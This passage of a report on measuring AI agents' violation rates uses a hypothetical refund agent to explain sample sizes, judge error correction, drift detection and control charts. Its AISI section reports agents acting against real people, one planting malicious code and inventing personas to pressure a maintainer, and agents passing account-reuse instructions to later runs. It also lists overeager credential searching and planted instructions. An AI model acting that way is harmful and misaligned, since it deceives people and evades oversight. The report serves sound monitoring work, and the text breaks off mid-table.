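The name "harm severity" is confusing because a higher score means milder violations. Counting only the runs with a violation stops a large number of clean runs from making the violations look mild.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average and treat any decline in safety as a failure that gains elsewhere cannot offset. But their combined safety score can still be high when violations are frequent. In the older results from Princeton University, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a compliance of 0.669 and a harm severity of 0.419. Its safety score is 1 − 0.331 × 0.581 = 0.81, although it broke a rule in a third of its runs. The shop should record the two parts separately, along with a count of the most serious violations.

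The weights are also more lenient than the judge's own severity labels. The judge rates each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions define 3.5 to 5.5 as medium, 6 to 8 as high, and 8.5 or above as critical. When converting these ratings into weights, the researchers count 1.5 to 5.5 as low, ratings above that and up to 8 as medium, and ratings above 8 as high. An exposure of personal data that the judge rates 7, or "high", therefore counts as medium and gets a weight of 0.5. The finding that most violations were of low or moderate severity depends partly on this conversion.

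### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose each pass through the probe set gives a score with standard deviation σ, and the shop makes n passes with an old version and n with a new one. The average of n passes has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the two averages has variance 2σ²/n and standard error σ√(2/n).

If the versions are equally good, chance alone will produce a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors, in one direction or the other, 5% of the time. That is the usual threshold for calling a difference real. If there is a true difference of Δ, the measured difference will vary around Δ. It will pass the threshold 80% of the time if Δ is 0.84 standard errors above it. Writing z₁ for 1.96 and z₂ for 0.84, the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect is

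Δ = (z₁ + z₂) σ √(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

With σ = 1.5 percentage points, the median in the KTH study, detecting a 2-point difference takes 8.8 passes and detecting a 1-point difference takes 35.3, which round up to the 9 and 36 that Bjarnason and colleagues list. Each pass in their study covers 500 tasks, so detecting a 1-point improvement would take 18,000 runs of each version.

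A smaller probe set barely reduces the total number of runs needed. With 50 tasks instead of 500, random variation averages out less within each pass, so σ rises by a factor of about √10, to 4.7. Detecting a 2-point difference would then take about 89 passes, or 4,450 runs, compared with 4,500 runs for nine passes through 500 tasks.

The formula assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution and that the shop knows σ. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the scores from their twelve configurations for normality, and eleven passed, although ten scores per configuration are too few to reveal anything but large departures. Not knowing σ is a bigger problem. If the shop estimates it as 1.5 from ten passes, the true value could easily be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7, and detecting a 1-point difference could take anywhere from 17 to 118 passes. The shop should treat the formula's answer as a rough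 estimate of the passes it needs.

Whether to spend that budget on more repeats or more tasks depends on what the shop wants to measure. Princeton University's comment to NIST separates variation between attempts at the same task from variation that comes from the choice of tasks. Repeats reduce only the uncertainty caused by variation between attempts. Suppose the shop runs 100 randomly chosen cases five times each. For the agent that solves every case 80% of the time, every run adds information, and the standard error of its success rate is 1.8 points. For the agent that always solves the same 80% of cases, the four repeats of each case add no information, and the standard error is 4 points, the same as with one run per case. To estimate success on new cases, running 500 different cases once each is at least as good for either agent. Repeats are necessary for measuring consistency, and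 they also help when the shop compares two versions on the same probes.

### Rare violations

A baseline for rare harm needs far more runs than a baseline for success. Suppose the refund agent handles 300 randomly chosen cases without a single violation. If its true violation rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The shop can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. In general, with n clean runs the limit is

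p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The shop's real violation rate is 0.5%, and an agent with that rate would handle 300 cases without a violation 22% of the time. Lowering the upper limit on the rate to 0.5% would take 598 runs without a violation, and lowering it to 0.1% would take nearly 3,000. A single violation among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation holds only for separate cases drawn from the same mix as live work. Running 60 cases five times each also gives 300 runs, but if the agent does the same thing every time it runs a given case, those runs count as 60 observations and the limit is about 5%. A probe set without gift cards will never reveal a flaw that affects only gift-card orders, however often the shop runs it.

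Detecting a change in a low rate is harder still. The same reasoning about sample size applies, except that the variance of a single pass-or-fail run is p(1 − p), and the two versions have different rates:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For p₁ = 0.5% and p₂ = 1%, this gives 7.85 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 4,700 runs of each version. In live use, that doubling would mean another 100 wrong refunds a month. A test of 300 cases would produce an average of 1.5 violations from the better version and 3 from the worse one, too few to tell the versions apart.

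The number of runs needed to detect a doubling is roughly inversely proportional to the violation rate, so it helps to test where violations are common. The shop's agent wrongly pays about 3% of claims made just after the thirty-day limit. Detecting a rise to 6% on these claims takes about 750 runs of each version instead of 4,700, and detecting a jump to 15% takes fewer than 100. These runs cover only late claims, so an agent could do well on them and still refund the wrong amount on other orders.

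### A baseline for the refund agent

The shop could realistically run 600 randomly chosen past cases once each, run 50 of them nine more times to measure consistency, and run the 200 late claims once each. That makes 1,250 runs, and reading them all would take more than three months of review capacity. A program can check most of the runs by comparing the payment record with the delivery date and the price paid. People can then review the violations it reports and a sample of the runs it passes, and check whether the agent followed the rules that need judgement.

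Suppose the agent wrongly pays 2 of the 600 ordinary cases and 6 of the 200 late claims. The measured rate on ordinary cases is 0.3%, but a true rate from 0.04% to 1.2% could plausibly have produced that result, so the shop should record the counts and the range as well as the percentage. It should also keep the trajectories, the grading rules and the full list of versions and settings, because somebody may later want to measure something that nobody thought of before release.

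The late claims are worth running again a week later, before release and with nothing deliberately changed. If wrong payments rise from 6 to 20, the increase is too large to attribute to chance. Something the shop thought it was holding constant is still changing, perhaps the test clock, a stored reply or the supplier's model, and the baseline won't be reliable until an engineer finds it.

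## Estimating how often harm occurs in live use

The baseline describes how the refund agent handled old cases in a test database. Once the agent serves real customers, the shop has to estimate its violation rate from live runs, for which nobody has worked out the right answers in advance. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to describe practitioners' difficulties with this work. A recurring complaint is the lack of "ground truth", meaning labels reliable enough to check a system's output against. In live use, such labels often come late, cost a lot or never come.

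### What to record

The shop can't split its violation rate by task type if nobody recorded the type. For each run, it should keep:

| Record | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and settings | Model, prompt, tools and memory in use that day | Linking a change in the rate to a change in the agent |
| Task type and amount at stake | Damaged kettle, 40 dollars | Splitting and weighting the rate |
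| Tool calls, with inputs and results | Order lookup, then payment | Seeing whether the agent checked the delivery date |
| Permissions held and used | Could refund up to 5,000 dollars, refunded 40 | Judging how much harm was possible |
| Anything that stopped an action | Payment tool rejected a second refund | Counting near misses |
| Outcome, from a source other than the agent | Payment ledger, later return of the goods | Catching false claims of success |
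| Labels | Verdict of the judge, its version, any human verdict | Correcting for the judge's errors |

Runs in which nothing went wrong need a record too, because they make up most of the denominator.

The shop's chat software, model supplier and payment processor usually each keep their own share of these records, and the shop can join them only if every system stores the same run number. The supplier can't do this for the shop. Anthropic explains in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to group its customers' requests into sessions, so it had to analyse their agents' tool calls one at a time.

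Some errors take weeks to discover, for example when a customer never sends back the goods. If the shop works out the rates for January and June on 1 July, January will look worse simply because there has been more time to discover its errors. The shop should measure each month's rate after the same delay, say 60 days after the month ends.

Refund trajectories contain names, addresses and sometimes bank details. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that a company may be unable to share activity logs legally without consent, and another that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can identify a user even if the log omits the name. The shop could keep the structured fields for every run, with a code in place of the customer's name, and keep the full text for a limited time, only for disputed cases and a random sample of runs. It has to keep the disputed cases separate from the random sample,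 because they can't be used to estimate how often harm occurs. Storage is a smaller problem for the shop. At 100 kilobytes a run, its trajectories would fill 2 gigabytes a month, though agents that work for hours produce far more.

### From a count to a rate

Suppose the staff find two wrong refunds in March and four in April. If they read 200 randomly chosen trajectories in March and 400 in April, the rate in their sample is 1% in both months, and the count doubled only because they read twice as many trajectories.

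A rate should also be reported with an interval. In a typical month the staff read 400 random trajectories and find two wrong refunds, or 0.5%. If the true rate were 0.06%, a sample this size would contain two or more wrong refunds only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 1.8%, the sample would contain two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Those two rates are the limits of a 95% interval. For 20,000 cases a month, that is between 12 and about 360 wrong refunds. A year of reviews, with 24 wrong refunds in 4,800 trajectories, would narrow the interval to between 0.32% and 0.74%, but a yearly average can make it hard to see a rise that began in the autumn.

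Weighting by severity makes the estimate even less certain. Suppose 96 of the month's 100 wrong refunds are for 40 dollars and four are for 4,000. The shop loses 19,840 dollars, or 992 dollars per 1,000 cases, and the four large refunds account for 81% of the loss. A sample of 400 has about an 8% chance of including any of the four, so in most months it would make the losses look far too small. About once a year it would include a large refund, and scaling that case up to 20,000 cases would give an estimated loss of 200,000 dollars. It is better to report the number of violations in each severity class beside the weighted total, and to have a program check every large payment against the order.

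Splitting the rate by task type also makes each estimate less precise, because each type gets only part of the sample. With 20 types and a 95% interval for each, an average of about one interval per report will miss the true rate by chance. A manager who investigates whichever type looks worst this month will often be responding to random variation.

### When hard cases become more common

Data drift, a change in the mix of cases, can raise the total rate by itself. Suppose somebody knew the true figures for January and June:

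| Type of case | Wrong refunds, both months | January cases | January errors | June cases | June errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole order, within the time limit | 0.2% | 15,000 | 30 | 12,000 | 24 |
| Part of an order, within the time limit | 1% | 4,000 | 40 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Claim just after the time limit | 3% | 1,000 | 30 | 3,000 | 90 |
| All cases | | 20,000 | 100 (0.5%) | 20,000 | 164 (0.82%) |

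The total rises by 64% because late claims have tripled. To see whether the agent itself has changed, the shop can apply June's error rates to January's mix of cases:

0.75 × 0.2% + 0.20 × 1% + 0.05 × 3% = 0.5%

This is the *standardised rate*, and it matches January's. The shop should report both figures, because it lost money on 164 wrong refunds, whatever the reason. Standardising also helps when easy cases become more common, because the total can then fall even while the agent gets worse at every kind of case.

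The method only removes the effect of changes between the types that somebody has defined, not changes within a type. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, and estimated the value of each task by comparing it with freelance job postings. The value of the typical task rose by about 25%, with increases in almost every kind of work. If the more valuable tasks were also harder, an operator who standardised by kind of work would have missed most of the shift in difficulty. The users can change as well. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and over roughly the same period its longest stretches of unattended work got somewhat shorter. Anthropic thinks this may be partly because of the new users, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

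### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what attackers could do with new models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 exercise in which seven models made 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge on simulated company networks. In 10 of those attempts, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it.

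Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.0% to 14.6%. AISI counted 19 separate actions in those runs, but most belonged to one sustained effort, so runs are a better unit than actions.

The interval describes a mixture of very different agents. Nine of the 10 runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in all, so its rate was 21%, with an interval from 10% to 36%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the remaining one, in 35 runs, and the other five models had none in 44 runs combined. If AISI had given Mythos 5 more of the runs, the total would probably have been higher.

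The calculation also assumes the runs were independent, which they weren't. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval would widen to 2.7% to 18.1%.

AISI could at least calculate a rate, because it searched all 122 runs. Its security staff had noticed traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, which led them to one of the runs. If they had investigated only that run, they would have known about one case but had no rate. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute has since also scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations.

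The 8.2% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because AISI tested the agents under conditions that customers don't get. It gave them open internet access, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and did not tell them to leave real people alone. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. In other runs, an agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. It is also unclear what the agents believed. iTnews quotes one agent's reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet the agent seems to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

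Most of these conditions probably raised the rate, but by how much is unknown. A result with no violations would also have been hard to apply to ordinary use. If none of the 122 runs had contained a violation, the true rate could still have been as high as 2.4%. Even a rate of one in 100,000 would produce ten incidents a month in a product with a million monthly runs.

### Near misses

AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 10 runs, so a log that recorded only harm would have had no entries. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people's vigilance.

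A *near miss* is an event that would have led to harm if a safeguard, a person or luck hadn't prevented it. At the refund shop, the payment tool might reject a second refund for the same kettle, or a clerk might cancel a transfer in time. The agent might also pay without checking the delivery date and happen to be right.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than the harm they precede. Suppose the agent skips the date check in 4% of cases, and one skipped check in eight leads to a wrong refund. A sample of 400 trajectories would contain about 16 skipped checks and two wrong refunds. The interval for the rate of skipped checks would run from 2.3% to 6.4%, so its upper end would be less than three times its lower end. For wrong refunds, the upper end would be about 30 times the lower end. A large increase in skipped checks would therefore be detectable much sooner than a similar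 increase in wrong refunds.

An obvious objection is that frequent small errors may have different causes from rare grave ones. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- It is overeager, and goes beyond what the user authorised. One agent met an access error and began searching configuration files for other credentials.
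- It makes an honest mistake, for example by deleting something it wrongly takes to be its own.
- Somebody has planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads.
- The model pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice.

If the shop's near misses are mostly honest mistakes about dates, a clearer prompt could halve them without making it harder for a customer to plant instructions in an attached document. A falling number of near misses is therefore poor evidence that the worst risks are falling. Near misses are better evidence when a small error and a grave one share a step. An agent that skips the date check can wrongly refund a kettle or a 4,000-dollar order, so skipped checks are informative about both risks.

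The number of near misses also depends on the safeguards. If the shop sets its payment tool to reject late claims, many wrong refunds will become near misses even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Harm and near misses from the same cause therefore belong on one chart, as two parts of a total.

### From flags to a rate

The staff can read 400 trajectories a month, but a language-model judge can read all 20,000. The judge will miss some violations and flag some good runs. Its *sensitivity* is the share of violations it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good runs it passes. Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. Each month it flags 80 of the 100 wrong refunds and 1% of the 19,900 good runs, which is 199. It labels 98.9% of runs correctly, but 71% of its 279 flags are false alarms because good runs are so much more common than violations.

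The flagged rate is 279 in 20,000, or 1.395%, nearly three times the true rate. Codenotary, which sells monitoring software, publicised a flagged rate of its own. According to Techzine, the company's product monitors more than three million agent interactions a day and flags about 7% of them, which the article presents as 210,000 potentially unsafe or non-compliant events daily. Techzine gives no error rates for the product. If it wrongly flagged 7% of harmless interactions, the figure would be the same on a day when nothing went wrong. The product also flags activity such as heavy computing use, which does not necessarily break any rule.

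If the shop knows how accurate its judge is, it can work back to the true rate. Let r be the true violation rate, f the flagged rate, S the sensitivity and C the specificity. Flags come from violations that the judge catches and from good runs that it gets wrong, so

f = S r + (1 − C)(1 − r)

Solving for r gives

r = (f + C − 1) / (S + C − 1)

For the shop this is (0.01395 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00395 / 0.79 = 0.5%, the true rate. The numerator removes the false alarms, and dividing by the denominator scales up the rest to account for violations the judge missed.

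Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges, whose raw scores researchers often report without correction. The paper also shows that the raw score is too high when the true rate is below (1 − C) / (2 − S − C) and too low when it is above. For the shop's judge, this threshold is 0.01 / 0.21, or 4.8%, so the raw score will overstate any violation rate the shop is likely to see.

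Suppose the judge's specificity falls to 98.5%, perhaps because its supplier has updated the model behind it. The judge still catches 80 violations, but it wrongly flags about 299 good runs instead of 199. Total flags rise by 36%, to about 379, although the agent hasn't changed. The correction exaggerates this rise if the shop keeps using the old specificity. The flagged rate is now 1.89%, so the formula gives (0.0189 − 0.01) / 0.79, or 1.1%, and the violation rate seems to have more than doubled.

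The shop can guard against this by running the judge every month on a fixed set of labelled trajectories. Since the trajectories stay the same, any clear change in the verdicts must come from the judge. This check can't show how well the judge handles new kinds of case, so the shop also needs to add new trajectories from time to time and score them separately.

### How accurate judges are

Anthropic's account of Claude Code's auto mode gives error rates for its judge, a language model that checks the agent's tool calls before they take effect and blocks those the user hasn't authorised. The judge sees only the user's messages and the tool calls, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. A quick filter checks every call, and the model reasons at length only about those the filter flags.

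| Stage | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The figure for harmless calls is precise, with an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% miss rate is less certain because it comes from only 52 cases, and its interval runs from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic collected those cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. Actions that nobody noticed are therefore missing, and a judge may well find those harder to catch. The lower miss rate on synthetic cases doesn't show how often a judge would miss them, because the synthetic cases are artificial and involve a different kind of violation.

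In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A judge with this weakness will have a lower sensitivity on vague requests than on precise ones, so its overall sensitivity will change with the mix of requests.

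These rates are per call, so they can't be used directly in calculations about runs. If the judge wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless calls, and these errors are independent, a run of 20 harmless calls has a 7.7% chance of at least one false alarm, which means a specificity of only 92% per run.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper raised similar points. The researchers had GPT-5.4 compare 65,704 pairs of points. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, giving a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. A judge with that specificity would wrongly flag about 635 of the refund shop's good runs every month. Because the test included only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true specificity could be anywhere from 91.0% to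 99.3%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their final intervals and listed the assumption that the judge is equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs as a limitation.

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, one of the few reports by a laboratory on agents in live use, does not correct for classification errors. It drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents and had Claude classify them. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Sampling error on the 0.8% is small, with an interval from 0.78% to 0.82%. The labels are less certain because privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the calls by hand, though they checked the method against internal data where they could. If Claude wrongly marked 0.4% of reversible actions as irreversible, about half of the 0.8% would be false alarms.

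An irreversible action isn't necessarily a violation. Emails to customers can't be unsent, for example, but most are harmless. The figure for irreversible actions is closer to a measure of how often agents could make mistakes that would be hard to undo. Because Anthropic sampled calls, a task with 200 calls counts for 100 times as much as a task with two.

### How far to trust a corrected rate

The shop has to estimate its judge's accuracy from trajectories that people have labelled. If it labels m₀ good runs and m₁ violations, and the judge then reads n live runs, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

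[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² C(1 − C)/m₀ + r² S(1 − S)/m₁] / (S + C − 1)²

Suppose the staff use a whole month's capacity to label 300 good runs and 100 violations. The three terms in the brackets are about 0.0000007, 0.0000327 and 0.00000004, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. The standard error of the corrected rate is 0.73 percentage points, and the interval around 0.5% runs from zero to 1.9%. Reading 400 random trajectories without any judge gave almost the same interval.

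Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten examples of each kind first, then dividing the remaining labels to make the interval as short as possible. For the shop, that means labelling about 50 good runs for every violation. Even with 10,000 good runs, the interval would be about 0.2% to 0.8%, and the labelling would take more than two years.

With too few labels, the corrected rate can be negative. If the judge's true specificity is 99% but the shop estimates it at 98.5% from its sample, the formula gives (0.01395 − 0.015) / 0.785, or −0.13%. Lee and colleagues set such values to zero, but that zero doesn't mean the agent made no mistakes.

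A new version of the agent can also invalidate old measurements of the judge's accuracy. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. He measures a judge's quality by J = S + C − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad answers equally often. Any error in the judge's assumed accuracy grows by a factor of 1/J in the corrected rate. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. When Fiedler measured a judge's accuracy on one model's answers and reused it for the other's, one comparison ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. An operator who replaces the agent's model should therefore label some of the new agent's runs before comparing its corrected rate with the old one.

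The shop can avoid most of the trouble with specificity by having people read the 279 flagged runs. They would find the 80 real violations, so the shop would not need to estimate false alarms. Dividing 80 by the sensitivity of 0.8 gives 100 wrong refunds. If the shop had measured the sensitivity on 100 known violations, it could plausibly be from 71% to 87%, which would put the total between about 92 and 113. Reading the flagged runs is far more precise than either of the other methods, and it leaves 121 of the month's 400 reviews for other purposes.

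The precision depends on having 100 known violations that resemble those in live use. The staff find about two a month in random reading, so most of the 100 would have to come from tests, such as runs of the stored late claims. The judge might catch 80% of wrong payments on late claims, where it only has to compare two dates, but a much smaller share of refunds sent to the right customer for the wrong amount.

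## Deciding whether behaviour has changed

When the refund shop's engineer replayed 200 late claims, the old version of the agent wrongly paid 6 of them and the new version 31. In live use, the staff might find two wrong refunds in one month's random sample and four in the next. Chance could easily explain a rise from two to four, but would hardly ever produce one from 6 to 31. Statistical tests calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Some tests compare two fixed sets of runs, such as those before and after an update. Others apply to results that keep arriving, where the operator has to accept some false alarms to notice a real change sooner.

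### A permutation test, step by step

A *permutation test* compares two sets of results by shuffling them together. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses one to check whether a model accessed through an API has changed. Some suppliers return each token's log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A small change to a model may lower the probability of the most likely token from 62% to 60% but leave it the most likely. Such a change would show in the log-probability but not in the text.

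1. The tester sends the model the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The tester does this ten times before the suspected change and ten times after it.
2. For each token i, the tester averages the ten log-probabilities in each set, which gives aᵢ and bᵢ. With n different tokens, the test statistic is S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|. If a token is missing from one response, the lowest value in that response takes its place.
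3. S will be above zero even if nothing has changed, because rounding errors on the server vary with its load. To see how large S gets by chance, the tester mixes the twenty responses together, deals them at random into two groups of ten, and calculates S again. A computer repeats this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as in the real comparison. If it is below a chosen limit, such as 5%, the tester concludes that something has changed.

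If nothing has changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and the real division of the responses should look like any other. A permutation test checks this, but it needs enough responses. Six responses can be divided into a "before" group and an "after" group of three each in only 20 ways. Swapping the two groups gives a difference of the same size, so at least two of the 20 divisions match the real result, and the p-value cannot fall below 10%.

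The same test works on the late claims. The engineer pools the 400 results, which contain 37 wrong payments, and repeatedly shuffles them into two groups of 200. A split at least as uneven as 6 and 31 turns up in about 2 of every 100,000 shuffles. If wrong payments had only doubled, from 6 to 12, a split at least that uneven would turn up in more than one in five shuffles, so 200 claims per group are too few to confirm a doubling.

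Very small samples are a common reason for missing real differences. In simulations reported in *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), five runs of a prompt detected a large difference only 15% to 19% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs. Those figures come from chatbots that recommend brands, so they are only a rough guide for agents.

### How log-probability tracking performed

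Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by training them a little further, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights. They compared log-probability tracking with two other methods. AUC is the probability that a test on a changed model gives a higher statistic than a test on an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

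| Method | What it compares | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are for one sample an hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra test overlap a good deal, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower price. It was also much better at finding small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when the researchers had deleted about one weight in 1,000. To reach the same AUC, the algebra test needed one weight in 16 to be deleted, and model equality testing needed half.

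The researchers then sent "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each of which is one model served by one supplier. They compared each day's responses with the next day's, and flagged a change only when the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 a year per endpoint. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, and 34 of the 37 suspected changes were on open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same.

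No supplier confirmed any of these changes. Two of the suppliers the researchers contacted did not reply, and two said they could not share details. The threshold is so strict that most of the 37 changes are probably real, but comparing neighbouring days would miss a change that a supplier introduced gradually over several weeks.

### What a detected change does not show

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned log-probabilities. Where the method works, it detects changes that may not matter. At one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) distinguishes tests for any shift from tests for harmful shifts, since a harmless shift shouldn't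 set off an expensive response. For the refund shop, a change in log-probabilities is a reason to replay the late claims that day, and the replay will show whether the agent now pays more of them. The method also can't detect a change in the agent's memory, tools or customers, because the letter "x" never reaches them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without log-probabilities. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are practically tied as the most likely answer. Rounding errors make the answer flip between the two tokens even at temperature zero. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and the answer becomes the same every time. To find these prompts, the researchers send short random prompts three times each and keep those that produce different answers. They then record 50 answers to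 each of five border inputs as a reference, and three answers to each at every later check.

When a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, three responses will all match a quarter of the time by chance, so the method averages over five prompts. It had an AUC of about 0.9 on nine open-weight models. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year, compared with 14 cents for log-probability tracking, but each check uses fifteen requests rather than one, so the two methods cost about the same per request.

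The researchers checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. The supplier Together AI caused one of them when it redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different model, a switch recorded in its public changelog.

The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints. A server with fully repeatable arithmetic would probably have none, because it would return the same token every time it received the same input. The tester may also have to find new border inputs after each change.

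*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares the text of answers instead, using 800 short requests per check. In controlled trials, its monitor detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In live use, it flagged a change at the supplier Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. At another supplier, DeepInfra, nearly every check of one model in November 2025 signalled a change. Alarms are of little use for that endpoint because it has no stable behaviour to compare against.

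### A control chart for the refund agent

Monitoring differs from a single comparison because it has no natural end. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats it as a form of factory quality control. The operator reduces each interaction to a score, estimates how the score normally behaves, and sounds an alarm when a statistic crosses a limit. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, judge such a rule by the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed and the average delay between a real change and the alarm. Raising the limit makes false alarms less frequent but also delays the detection of real changes.

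The simplest rule is a *control chart*, which has limits k standard deviations above and below the normal average. The shop's staff read 400 random trajectories a month and find two wrong refunds on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. With k = 3, the upper limit is 6.2, so the alarm sounds at seven or more. The shop might prefer a threshold of six, which an unchanged agent would reach in 1.7% of months, or about once every five years. If the violation rate doubles to 1%, the sample will contain four wrong refunds on average. The chance of an alarm at the threshold of six is then 21% each month, so the average delay before detection is 1/0.21, or nearly five months.

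These figures depend on the shop knowing its normal rate, and its baseline test could not have distinguished a rate of 0.5% from one of 0.7%. If the true rate has always been 0.7%, the shop will see six or more wrong refunds in 6.5% of months, which means a false alarm about every 15 months.

Alarm limits developed on one agent can't be relied on for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes alarm rules that researchers developed on GPT-4o mini and then applied unchanged to two other models. One rule detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one of these models and 1 of 18 with the other. Another rule detected more, but also raised an alarm in 9 of 24 conversations that had not drifted.

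The operator also has to decide whether the baseline should move. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a group of agents that kept learning from each other about a changing world. Fixed limits soon produced repeated alarms about this legitimate learning. Limits based on the previous 200 steps avoided these alarms and still caught an agent whose sabotage of the group built up over 10 steps. When the sabotage built up over 800 steps, the limits moved with it and the chart raised few alarms.

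If the refund shop recalculated its average every few months, it could likewise miss a slow rise from two wrong refunds to four. It is safer to keep the original baseline until somebody has examined and accepted a change.

### Adding up weak evidence

A control chart treats each month separately. Three months with four, five and four wrong refunds would not set off an alarm set at six, although together they are quite strong evidence of a rise. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up evidence across months. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces it to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page and explains that it is based on a likelihood ratio.

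For the shop, the ratio compares how likely a month's count X is if the rate has doubled with how likely it is if nothing has changed. When events are rare and independent, as wrong refunds roughly are, the probability of X events with an average of m is mˣe⁻ᵐ/X!. Dividing the formula for m = 4 by the formula for m = 2 leaves

2ˣ × e⁻²

The logarithm of this to base 2 is X − 2/ln 2, or X − 2.885. A month with three or more wrong refunds is therefore evidence for a doubling, and a month with two or fewer is evidence against it. The CUSUM adds these amounts and never goes below zero:

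S = max(0, S + X − 2.885)

S can't fall below zero, so a long good spell doesn't hide a later rise. Suppose the shop sounds the alarm when S reaches 4. Monthly counts of four, five and four take S from 0 to 1.115, then 3.23, then 4.345, so the alarm sounds in the third month.

The average performance of each rule follows from the same probabilities:

| Rule | Months until a false alarm | Months to detect a doubling | Months to detect a tripling |
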